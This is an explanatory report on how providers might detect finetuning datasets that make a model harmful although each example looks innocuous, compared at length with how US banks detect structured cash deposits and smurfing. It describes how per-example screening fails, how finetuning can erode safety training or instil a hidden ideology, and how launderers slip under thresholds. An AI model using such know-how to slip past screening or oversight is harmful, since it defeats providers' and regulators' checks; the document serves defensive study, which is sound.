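# Detecting harmful finetuning jobs whose training examples each look innocuous

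## How finetuning services work and what checking them involves

Finetuning means further training an existing AI model on a comparatively small set of examples so that it does one kind of work better or answers in a particular style. Several AI companies sell this as a service. Usually, a customer uploads example conversations, the company trains a copy of one of its models on them, and the customer then uses that copy through the company's servers. A finetuning job is one such request and the resulting model.

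Finetuning on a customer's data can change a model's behavior in ways no provider wants. The finetuned model may answer requests that the original refused, or give advice that the original would not have given. Providers therefore screen jobs, and the obvious method is to read the training examples and reject the bad ones. This fails when a dataset makes a model harmful even though each example is innocuous, meaning that a competent reviewer who saw it alone would pass it. To catch such a job, a provider has to look beyond individual examples.

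### From a pretrained model to a private one

The models are large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, and training adjusts those numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, divides the making of a model into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an immense amount of text and other material through the network, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for use. This includes safety training, in which the developer rewards replies that people prefer and penalizes others until the model declines, for instance,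 to help with a weapon. Safety training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so later training can undo it.

A customer's finetuning job continues a model's training from where the developer stopped. The most common form, supervised finetuning, needs prompts paired with the replies the customer wants. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the training file contains at least ten example conversations, one per line, and fifty well-made examples are a sensible start. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the job.

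The training software then goes through the examples in small batches. For each example it computes a loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the desired reply:

ℓ(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt and yₜ for the t-th token of the reply. The software computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. After many such steps, often over several passes through the file, replies like the customer's become more probable whether or not they are wise or safe, because the formula doesn't take either into account.

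The finetuned model is private. A customer who finetunes a model on Microsoft's cloud for use through an API (an interface by which one program calls another) has exclusive use of it and can delete it, but cannot download it. Because the model stays on the provider's machines, *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending against harmful finetuning, holds the provider completely responsible for safety. That seems a little strong, since the customer chose the data, but the provider is usually the only party that has the uploaded file, the original model and the finetuned model, and it can withhold the finetuned model.

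OpenAI is closing its self-serve finetuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. It shut out organizations new to finetuning on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 those that had not used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers will lose the ability to create new jobs on January 6, 2027, though their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Other finetuning services are growing. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the company's service, Tinker, started with 14 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone may download, and added more than 20 within a year. With Tinker, the customer's own program keeps the data and runs the training loop, and it calls Tinker to compute gradients and update weights. The provider therefore receives a stream of batches instead of a file, and would have to piece the dataset together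 before it could judge the whole. Anyone with enough hardware can also finetune an open-weight model on their own machines, without a provider checking the job.

### Why the harm is not a sum

If every example carried its own portion of harm, and the harm of a dataset were the total, a reviewer who found nothing in each example could safely pass the file. Training does not add things up in that way. Let gᵢ be the push that example i gives the weights, and split it into a part c that all the examples share and a part rᵢ peculiar to that example. Over n examples the pushes come to

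Σ gᵢ = n·c + Σ rᵢ

The shared part grows in proportion to n. The parts peculiar to each example largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only like the square root of n. Over 200 examples, the ratio of the shared part to the rest grows by a factor of about 14. This is simplified, because the weights change after every step and the pushes change with them, but it explains why a trait too faint to notice in one example can dominate what a model learns from 200.

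An experiment with coins also shows how weak evidence adds up. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) finetuned models on the outcomes of individual coin flips, and the models could afterwards state whether a coin was biased. A single head favors a 70% bias towards heads over a fair coin by only 1.4 to one, but seventy heads in a hundred flips favor it by about 3,700 to one.

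In another of their experiments, the training data consisted of distances and directions between well-known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". A single distance only places a city somewhere on a circle, so finding its exact location requires combining several distances. The researchers kept the known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer. After training on about 5,000 statements per place, the models could identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and say what people ate there, with accuracy well above chance, although no training example contained any of this. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in a model's prompt, it essentially failed on the cities and the coins.

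That last result should worry anyone who hopes to screen a file by having a model read some of it, but perhaps only slightly. The researchers used GPT-3.5, did not let it reason step by step, and did not try to optimize the reading condition. A current model allowed to work through the calculations would surely do better. The learning itself was also unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

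The examples in a file may share an attitude as well as a harmless fact such as a city's location. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on files of 50 to 200 question-and-answer pairs. Each file kept to a narrow subject, and most of the pairs were factually defensible. A file of economics answers, written in dry academic prose with a consistent political lean, shifted the model's views on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects that the file didn't cover.

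Researchers have not settled why finetuning on a narrow file changes a model's behavior so broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes two explanations. The inference account is that the model uses the training data as evidence about the kind of speaker it is imitating, which then shapes its replies on every subject. The accumulation account is that some of the weight changes that serve the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behavior. Nadaf found that a model had, before any harmful finetuning, an internal structure for the speaker's character that was shared across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this structure during harmful finetuning cut the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. These results fit the inference account better, but they come from one model with 14 billion parameters, and the blocking also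 eliminated the narrow behavior that the data taught. The harmful data in these experiments was also visibly harmful (reckless advice, insecure code), so the results are better evidence about why effects spread than about how innocuous examples come to have them.

### Where a provider can look

An example-level check judges each training example separately. It can run as soon as the file arrives, before the provider has spent anything on training, and it is easy to automate. A classifier scores every line for content such as hate or violence, and the provider rejects lines or whole files that score above some limit. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checks on individual examples are fundamentally limited in how well they can prevent misuse of finetuning.

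A dataset-level check also belongs between upload and training, but it judges the file as a whole rather than one example at a time. In the coin example, it would count the heads instead of inspecting each flip. Deciding what to count is hard because the examples in any usable training file share many features. The answers might all be short, all be about tax, or all sound like a cheerful shop assistant. Most of these features are what the customer wants the model to learn, so a check that flagged every strong pattern would flag every well-made file.

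A behavioral check tests what the finetuned model does, after training and before the customer may use it. In early 2025 Microsoft automatically scanned the training data, which could stop the job, and also evaluated the finished model before deployment. A behavioral check can catch a harmful model even if no one understands what in the data made it harmful. However, the provider has to pay for the training first and can try only a limited number of prompts. A model that does well on a standard list of prompts may still behave badly on something the list leaves out.

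Testers can narrow that gap through targeted elicitation, which means testing the finetuned model with prompts based on clues in its training data. This requires access to both the data and the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assume that a defender has the dataset, the original model and the finetuned model before deployment. Comparing the two models is useful because a bad answer that both give is not evidence against the customer's data.

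### What "harmful" covers

A customer may intend harm. Such a customer knows what the model is for and has every reason to make the file look ordinary.

Other customers weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes two models of the time that complied with more harmful requests after finetuning on popular, entirely benign datasets, though data chosen to do damage had a larger effect. Graham and colleagues similarly distinguish practitioners who unknowingly produce a politically biased model from adversaries who set out to make one.

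A customer who means harm and one who doesn't could upload the same file, so the provider can't reliably infer intent from the data or the model's behavior. Intent still affects what the provider should do next. A customer who meant harm should probably lose access, but if a company's customer-service bot has accidentally stopped refusing dangerous requests, the provider should tell the company, which would presumably be glad to know.

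Other datasets are harmless but look odd. Egler and colleagues' harmless test jobs included a file in Kashmiri, a language for which little training text exists, and a file of protein data. Few reviewers could read either, and a check that treats unfamiliar data as suspicious will flag both. Such mistakes hurt people whose work is unusual but legitimate.

The sensible rule is to count a job as harmful if the model it produces is harmful, whatever the customer intended. Under this rule, the Kashmiri file is a harmless job, however strange it looks. Results from tests that use different rules are hard to compare. A check that misses accidentally harmful jobs will score worse if the testers count those jobs as harmful than if they leave them out.

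### Measuring a check

The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful jobs that a check flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless jobs that it flags. Many checks produce a score, and the provider sets the threshold at which a job is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful jobs but also more harmless ones, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Egler and colleagues therefore report their detection rate at a set false positive rate.

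Neither number tells a reviewer with a flagged job on the desk how likely that job is to be harmful. The share of flagged jobs that are harmful is the precision, and it depends also on the base rate, b, the share of all jobs that are harmful before any check is run. Out of N jobs, N·b are harmful, and the check flags d·N·b of them. It also flags f·N·(1−b) of the harmless ones. Dividing the harmful flagged jobs by all the flagged jobs makes N cancel:

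precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1−b))

The relation is easier to grasp as odds:

precision / (1−precision) = (d/f) · b/(1−b)

A flag multiplies the odds that a job is harmful by d/f, where d is the share of harmful jobs that are flagged and f is the share of harmless jobs that are flagged. When harmful jobs are rare, those odds start very low, and because d cannot exceed 1, only a very small f can raise them far. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits its performance.

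A provider can estimate f by running the check on ordinary jobs. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on which harmful jobs are in the test, and an opponent who learns how the check works will submit different ones. The base rate is the hardest to estimate because a provider can count the harmful jobs it caught but not the ones it missed.

Banks face the same arithmetic when they look for money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money. US banks must report large cash transactions, and some customers arrange their transactions to stay under the reporting limit, an offense known as structuring. Each deposit looks ordinary on its own, so banks run software over many transactions at once, have staff review the alerts, and report to the Treasury whatever still looks suspicious. The comparison with a finetuning file full of innocuous examples is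 useful but limited. A bank can add up deposits and knows which reporting limit the customer is trying to avoid, but nobody has a comparable total for training examples, which combine through a weight update. Unlike a bank, though, a finetuning provider can test the finished product privately before anyone uses it.

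## How American banks look for payments split to avoid reporting

The American system for spotting split payments starts with the currency transaction report (CTR), which requires no suspicion. Under rules that go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must file a CTR with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day.

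### Adding up a day's cash

A bank adds up a person's cash transactions over the day, because otherwise anyone could avoid a report by making two deposits of $6,000. It counts cash coming in separately from cash going out, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 stays under the limit on both. Under *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which FinCEN issued jointly with four banking regulators, the total includes transactions that somebody else makes on the person's behalf. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and sends an employee to deposit $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must report the $11,000 total.

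The IRS calls a currency transaction report (CTR) built from several transactions an "aggregated CTR" in *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), which summarizes how its criminal investigators use these filings. Most of their investigations in fiscal 2025 that had a linked CTR had at least one aggregated CTR.

Banks can do this addition easily because regulators specify what to add, for whom and over what period. But somebody with $18,000 can keep every total under $10,000 by depositing half on Monday and half on Tuesday, or by using two banks on the same day. FinCEN sometimes lowers the limit in areas that concern it, though people can split their cash to stay under a lower limit too. According to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, check cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in selected zip codes along the southwest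 border must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until March 1, 2027.

### An offense defined by its purpose

Congress dealt with the gaps by making it a crime to exploit them. The offense, called structuring, is in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, and FinCEN's regulations define it broadly. A person can commit it alone or with others, in one or more transactions, in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days and "in any manner". FinCEN points out that the sums don't have to exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day, so three deposits of $4,000 can be structuring. But the person must act for the purpose of evading the CTR requirement, so even a hundred deposits of $9,900 can be legal if they were made for another reason.

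The cash doesn't have to come from crime either. The leading case, the Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), began in October 1988, when Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay. According to Pomeroy-Murphy's case brief *Ratzlaf v. United States*, he came back with $100,000 in cash, and an employee told him that casinos and banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. Ratzlaf then went to local banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. Prosecutors charged him with structuring.

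At the time, the criminal penalty applied only to someone who "willfully" violated the law. The Supreme Court had to decide whether Ratzlaf must have known that splitting the money was itself illegal, or whether it was enough that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. Until one disagreed in 1993, the courts of appeals had agreed that prosecutors didn't need to prove knowledge of the law, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. The Supreme Court ruled for Ratzlaf by five votes to four, holding that the government must prove a defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

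In September 1994 Congress undid this by giving structuring its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and set out to evade it, but ignorance of the law against structuring is no longer a defense. Ratzlaf went from bank to bank right after the casino employee's explanation, which would probably have been enough to convict him under the new wording.

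A bank has to guess at a customer's purpose mostly from amounts, dates and account numbers, whereas a court can hear evidence about what a defendant knew and wanted.

### From alert to report

Anyone who knows the $10,000 rule can plan around it, so since 1996 banks have also filed suspicious activity reports (SARs), which depend on judgment. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, an economic analysis of money laundering enforcement, Takáts (2006) notes that the authorities deliberately left "suspicion" vague. Launderers then have no simple rule to plan around, and banks have to keep learning how people launder money. The vagueness also leaves banks unsure when they have reported enough.

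A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on one or more transactions totaling at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a reporting requirement. Some other kinds of suspicion also require a SAR. The work usually starts with an alert, a case that an automated system flags for closer review because of a pattern such as repeated cash deposits just below $10,000. Baer (2017) told Congress on the banks' behalf, in *Greg Baer Testimony*, that an alert can also come from outside the account, such as from bad press about a customer.

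An investigator in the bank's compliance department then looks at the customer's history and either closes the alert or recommends a SAR. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts, and up to 60 if it has no suspect at first. FinCEN's 2025 guidance also clarified that a bank doesn't have to record why it decided against a SAR, or run a separate review after filing one to see whether the customer has continued the suspicious activity. Banks had come to treat both steps as required.

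The bank must not tell the customer that a SAR exists, but it may discuss the facts behind one. In September 2026 regulators confirmed that a bank can ask customers what a transaction is for or where the money came from, as Morrison Foerster reported. These questions are useful when a bank suspects structuring, because an honest customer often has an ordinary explanation that the bank can check.

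### A café and a structurer

Suppose a café owner and a man with $74,000 in cash use the same bank. Each makes the same eight cash deposits, on Mondays and Thursdays over four weeks: $9,200, $8,700, $9,600, $9,100, $9,400, $8,900, $9,700 and $9,400. The bank files no currency transaction report (CTR) on either of them, because no day's total passes $10,000. Only the man has committed a crime, because he started with the whole $74,000 and split it to avoid a report. The café owner goes to the bank before her takings reach $10,000 because her insurance covers no more than that on the premises.

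The bank's software will reasonably raise an alert on both accounts. Like a flag on a finetuning job, the deposit amounts can shift the odds only if they are more likely from one kind of customer than from the other. These two customers made identical deposits, so the amounts give the investigator no reason to suspect him more than her.

A longer record of deposits below $10,000 doesn't help when an innocent explanation predicts it equally well. The café owner in the example always stays below $10,000 because of the insurance, so even 40 deposits would leave the factor at one. A longer record would help if the alternative were an ordinary café that goes to the bank on fixed days and has more than $10,000 to deposit one time in five. The chance that eight of its deposits in a row would all fall below the limit is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so an unbroken run is about six times as likely from somebody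 who always stays below on purpose. After 40 deposits, the chance for the ordinary café is only about 1 in 7,500.

The investigator has to look for facts that fit one explanation but not the other. A café that deposits $18,500 in cash a week should also have card sales, suppliers to pay and similar deposits from last year, and its deposits should fall when it closes for a holiday. The owner can produce the insurance policy. The best evidence of purpose would be a customer reacting to the reporting rule itself, for instance by bringing $12,000 to the counter and taking back $2,500 when the teller mentions a CTR.

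In October 2025 guidance, regulators including FinCEN confirmed that a transaction or series of transactions at or near $10,000 does not by itself require a bank to file a SAR, unless the bank has some reason to suspect an attempt to evade the CTR rule. FinCEN (2025) explained in its announcement that it wanted to spare banks work that doesn't produce anything law enforcement needs. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, warned against "overwhelming the system with noise".

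The guidance did not change the law. Banks may still use software that flags deposits near the limit, and they should still design their programs to detect structuring. But if an investigator finds nothing suspicious beyond the amounts, a cautious bank can now close the alert without worrying that it has broken a rule. Careful structurers who leave no other trace will sometimes go unreported as a result. That seems acceptable, because many honest businesses, such as cafés, also make deposits near the limit.

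### When the deposits go to several banks

The structurer could have made detection harder by splitting the eight deposits evenly among four banks. Each bank would then have seen only two deposits of about $9,000, which hardly justify an alert. Ratzlaf also bought his checks from several banks, so no single bank could have discovered the whole sum, however careful it was.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets registered financial institutions share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist financing. More than 7,200 institutions had registered in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. About 1,690 of them mentioned such sharing in a total of about 65,480 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of those filed that year. Banks may share information more often than they mention it, but the practice still looks rare.

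Sharing information between banks is voluntary, and a bank generally needs some suspicion before it knows which banks to ask and what to ask about. In a well-split scheme, each bank's share of the deposits is too small to raise that suspicion. Algorithms that trace payments through a network of accounts can look for the whole pattern, but only in data that someone has already combined.

### How many alerts and reports lead anywhere

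Financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million and 20.6 million in fiscal 2022. Few of these reports start a criminal case. At the IRS, 11.7% of criminal investigations opened in fiscal 2025 began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing. SARs accounted for 89.3% of those and CTRs for 9.2%, so SARs started about one in ten IRS criminal investigations and CTRs about one in a hundred.

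In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthony (2026) took these figures as proof that the system doesn't work. The 275 in his title is slightly too low. He read the 11.7% as the share of investigations that SARs alone had started, but it covers filings of all kinds, which would have started about 308 of the 2,631 IRS investigations he estimated. The correction hardly affects his argument that investigators mainly use the reports after they have noticed a crime some other way, and could get a warrant for the same information.

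This is partly right, but the number of investigations started is too narrow a measure. It covers one agency, and a report can also help in a case that began with a tip. Of the cases the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6% had at least one filing linked to the main subject. That figure overstates the reports' value, because anyone who handles a lot of cash accumulates CTRs, so a link doesn't show that the report helped. Similarly, FinCEN describes 5,957 people the FBI arrested that year as tied to these reports, but nobody has published how many of them the FBI would have caught anyway.

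Figures on alerts are scarcer and older. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and has long complained about the cost of these rules, surveyed 19 of its members about the previous year. According to its report, *Getting to Effectiveness*, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or one SAR for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about 4% of its SARs. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. This estimate is rough because one SAR can draw on several alerts and the second rate is a median across banks.

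Structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded alert types, and 3,545 of their structuring SARs led to inquiries. The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion a year on this area of compliance. They spent less than $150 per alert on reviews, since the money also paid for other work, such as CTRs and checks on new customers.

We can't conclude that 96% of alerts, or 96% of SARs, were false positives. Investigators make mistakes, so some closed alerts will have concerned real structurers. A SAR that nobody follows up may also be correct. Perhaps the sum was small, or the local prosecutor had bigger cases. An alert on an honest customer, such as the café, is a false positive for the software, while a SAR on an innocent customer is a false positive of the whole process, whether or not anyone reads it. Takáts mentions that somebody falsely reported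 Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering.

Even a perfect count of wrong alerts would not be enough to calculate the software's false positive rate, because the rate also depends on how many honest customers the software checked and did not flag.

Banks can't easily work out their precision either, because they seldom learn how their reports turned out. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* observes that reviewers judge a SAR largely when the bank files it, by whether it is clearly written and has the right boxes checked. A bank can meet that standard for years without learning whether its reports were useful.

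### Why penalties can produce too many reports

Baer told Congress that compliance officers had a strong incentive to produce as many alerts and suspicious activity reports (SARs) as possible. A "defensive" report protects the bank if the customer later turns out to be a criminal, and an unnecessary one does the bank little harm. Baer was speaking for the banks, which would like fewer obligations, but Takáts had already shown with a formal model that this incentive can exist and can hurt the government too.

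In the model, a bank handles a transfer that is money laundering with probability α. If the bank looks into the transfer, it receives a signal, high or low, that is correct with probability δ. Takáts works with symbols, but for illustration, suppose α is 1% and δ is 90%. Out of 10,000 transfers, 100 are laundering. The bank gets a high signal on 90 of these, and also on 990 of the 9,900 legal transfers. If it reports only the high signals, the government receives 1,080 reports, and 8.3% of them concern laundering. Only 0.11% of the unreported transfers are laundering. The government can therefore concentrate its investigators on the reports.

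The bank, however, pays a fine F only when it fails to report a transfer that the government later prosecutes as laundering. It pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer, just the cost c of preparing the report. Even when the signal is low, reporting is the cheaper choice if

β₀ · I₀ · F > c

Here β₀ is the probability of laundering given a low signal, 0.11% in the example, and I₀ is the probability that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transfer. If I₀ is 1% and a report costs $100 to prepare, the two sides are equal at a fine of about $8.9 million. With any larger fine, the bank saves money by reporting everything. The government then gets reports on all 10,000 transfers, 1% of which involve laundering, and the reports no longer help it tell which ones do. Takáts calls this crying wolf.

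Very low fines don't work either, because the bank would rather risk the fine than pay to look into transfers at all. If looking into a transfer costs $10, the fine in this example must be at least about $230,000. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first go up and later drop back to where they started. At that point society is worse off than with no fines, because it pays for monitoring and paperwork but gets no more prosecutions.

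In the model, fines should fall as the crime gets worse, which is the opposite of what most legislators would do. When laundering does more harm, the government investigates harder, including where it has no report, so I₀ rises and a smaller fine is enough to make banks report everything. Takáts also proposed charging banks a fee for each report, which raises c and makes them think before filing, and giving banks with good records a period free from fines.

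How well this describes real banks depends largely on the assumption that the government sees only whether a bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was. A real SAR includes a written account of the facts. If banks attached an honest probability of guilt to each report, investigators could start with the most suspicious ones, and extra reports would do much less damage. But a bank that files because it fears a fine has little incentive to admit that it thinks the customer is innocent. Someone also has to read the written accounts, which is difficult when there are 4.8 million of them.

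The American evidence that Takáts gathered fits the model but does not prove it. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of SARs that banks and similar institutions filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Takáts argued that the amount of laundering had stayed about the same, but prosecutors could have had other reasons for bringing fewer cases, especially a change in priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

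Evidence from Italy points partly the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to compare banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Banks reported more after inspections, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting until fines become excessive. But it means that a rise in reports after a crackdown isn't, on its own, a sign that banks are crying wolf.

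### The proposed rule of 2026

American regulators now seem to agree that banks spend too much effort on unimportant cases. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed what it called a fundamental reform of the requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programs. Banks would have to set up programs that work in practice, direct resources to higher-risk customers and activities, and consider national priorities when they assess their risks. FinCEN would also have a larger role in supervising them. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, under which its supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and focus less on isolated or technical ones.

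In the model, a bank that expects no penalty for an occasional honest miss faces a lower F for each transfer it leaves unreported, so it has less reason to report the café. Banks that willfully break the rules would still face large fines. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty ever against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

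In September, PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also considering higher reporting thresholds for both CTRs and SARs, and rules that take account of how long a bank has known a customer. A café that has used the same branch for ten years would presumably benefit. According to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering*, a study by Congress's audit office, doubling both thresholds would have cut CTRs by 65% and SARs by 21% in 2018. Industry groups told the auditors they liked the idea. Law enforcement agencies worried about losing intelligence. IRS figures lend some support to that concern, because at least two-thirds of the agency's investigations based solely on a CTR had a main subject with aggregated reports below $20,000.

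## Detecting split payments in transaction networks

A bank that adds up each customer's transactions can still miss smurfing, a scheme that spreads the money over several customers. Suppose a man with $36,000 of criminal money sends $9,000 to each of four people, called money mules, who all forward it to the same account. Every payment is modest, and each mule has only received some money and passed it on.

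Analysts can reveal the scheme by treating payments as a graph, in which each account is a point, or node, and each transfer is a line, or edge, from the payer to the payee. The $36,000 moves from one node to four others, then from those four to a sixth. Researchers call this shape scatter-gather. Here it consists of eight transfers, so somebody who reads them one at a time can't see it. In the reverse shape, gather-scatter, many accounts pay into one account, which then pays many others.

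### How GARG-AML scores an account

*GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) turns this shape into a score from −1 to 1 that a bank can calculate for every account. The calculation uses the account's second-order network, which contains the accounts it has dealt with directly (its partners), their partners, and all the links among them. In a pure smurfing scheme, the sender's partners are the mules, and the only account two steps away is the receiver. Every mule is linked to the receiver but not to any other mule.

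The basic version ignores the direction of payments. For an account with n partners and k accounts two steps away, the formula comes to

score = C / (n·k) − (P + Q) / (n(n−1)/2 + k(k−1)/2)

C is the number of links between partners and accounts two steps away, P is the number of links among the partners, and Q is the number among the accounts two steps away. Each fraction is the share of possible links that exist. In a smurfing scheme, the first fraction should be high and the second low.

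For the man with $36,000, n is 4 and k is 1. All four possible links between the mules and the receiver exist, so the first fraction is 4/4. The mules could form six pairs, but no pair has dealt with each other, so the second fraction is 0/6. His score is 1, the maximum. If two of the mules had once paid each other, his score would be 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

Now suppose that each mule also pays rent to a different landlord. Five accounts are then two steps away, and only eight of the 20 possible links between them and the mules exist. The score drops to 0.4, although the scheme hasn't changed. Mule accounts with ordinary activity are therefore much harder to find than accounts opened only for laundering.

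Money in a smurfing scheme flows one way, so Deprez and colleagues also tried a version that accounts for direction, but it usually did worse. In the basic version, each mule in a pure scheme scores 1, as does the sender. In the directed version, a mule scores only 0 or 0.18, depending on how one averages the parts, because no chain of payments leads from one mule to another and the formula puts the other mules in the wrong group. This is a serious flaw because most accounts in a smurfing scheme belong to mules.

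Neither version uses the amounts or dates of payments, so some innocent patterns look exactly like smurfing. A company that pays four employees who all shop at the same supermarket would also score 1 if those were the only payments. Amounts would help in this case, because employees spend a small part of their wages at the supermarket, while mules pass on nearly everything. Neither amounts nor dates would help if an insurer paid four households after a hailstorm and all four hired the same roofer. Each household would receive several thousand dollars and soon pay most of it to one account, as a mule would. An investigator would have to find out what the money was for.

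### Tests on simulated payments

Deprez and colleagues first tested the score on 66 artificial networks. Each started with 100 to 100,000 accounts, and they then added smurfing schemes. They measured performance mainly by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen launderer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest account. Guessing gives 0.5. The basic score averaged 0.88 for schemes with no connection to the rest of the network and 0.76 when new mule accounts linked existing customers. When existing customers served as the mules, it averaged 0.41, which is worse than guessing, perhaps for the reason illustrated by the rent example.

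The researchers then gave the scores of an account and its neighbors to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that software learns from labeled examples. This raised the AUC for existing customers to 0.74. Over all schemes, the tree's average precision was 94%, but that figure is misleading because launderers held between 40% and 74% of all accounts in a third of the networks, a higher share than at any bank.

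A simulator from IBM provides a harder test. Its smaller dataset, HI-Small, has 515,080 accounts and about 5 million transactions. About 0.4% of the accounts are launderers, defined as accounts with more than 10% of their transactions being laundering. The main comparison was with GraphSAGE, a neural network that learns from labeled graphs.

| Method | AUC | Launderers among the 1,000 highest scores |
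|---|---|---|
| GARG-AML, basic score | 0.61 | 16 |
| GARG-AML with a decision tree | 0.64 | 163 |
| GraphSAGE, number of links only | 0.78 | 40 |
| GraphSAGE, with amounts and other account data | 0.97 | 717 |

The basic score is better than chance, but 984 of its top thousand accounts were honest. Amounts, currencies and numbers of transactions evidently contain a lot of information that the shape doesn't. The comparison is a little unfair to GARG-AML, because the table covers all kinds of laundering and the score is designed to detect only smurfing. For scatter-gather schemes alone, the decision tree found 122 launderers in its top thousand and the full GraphSAGE found 153. The basic score also needs no labeled examples, and an investigator can see which links produced it, whereas it is hard to work out why a neural network gave an account a particular score.

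FlowScope, an older method that looks for accounts that money passes through without staying, did no better than chance on HI-Small. However, Deprez and colleagues chose settings that let it flag at most 90 accounts.

### Do launderers know the secret thresholds?

Unlike the $10,000 reporting limit, banks' own alert thresholds are secret, but a corrupt employee could leak them to launderers. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) develops a test for such leaks and applies it to Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen works.

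If launderers know a threshold, payments should pile up just below it and be scarce just above it. Economists call this bunching, and have studied it among taxpayers who report incomes just under a limit. To measure it, one needs to know how many payments there would be of each size if nobody were avoiding the threshold. Jensen and colleagues drew a histogram of payment sizes on a logarithmic scale and left out a range on both sides of the threshold. They fitted a smooth curve to the remaining bars and used it to predict the missing ones. They then calculated

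ζ = Σ (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) for bars below the threshold + Σ (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ) for bars above it

where nᵢ is the actual share of payments in bar i and n̂ᵢ is the predicted share. If the curve predicts 10% of payments just below the threshold and 8% just above it, and the bank finds 11% and 7.5%, then ζ is 1.5 percentage points. To allow for chance, they recalculated ζ on 10,000 random resamples of the data. They treated it as evidence of smurfing only if at least 95% of the results were above zero.

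The test assumes that launderers don't split the very largest payments, since splitting them would distort the curve, and that they prefer to stay just below a threshold, since making many tiny payments is more work. Jensen and colleagues discuss both assumptions but don't test them.

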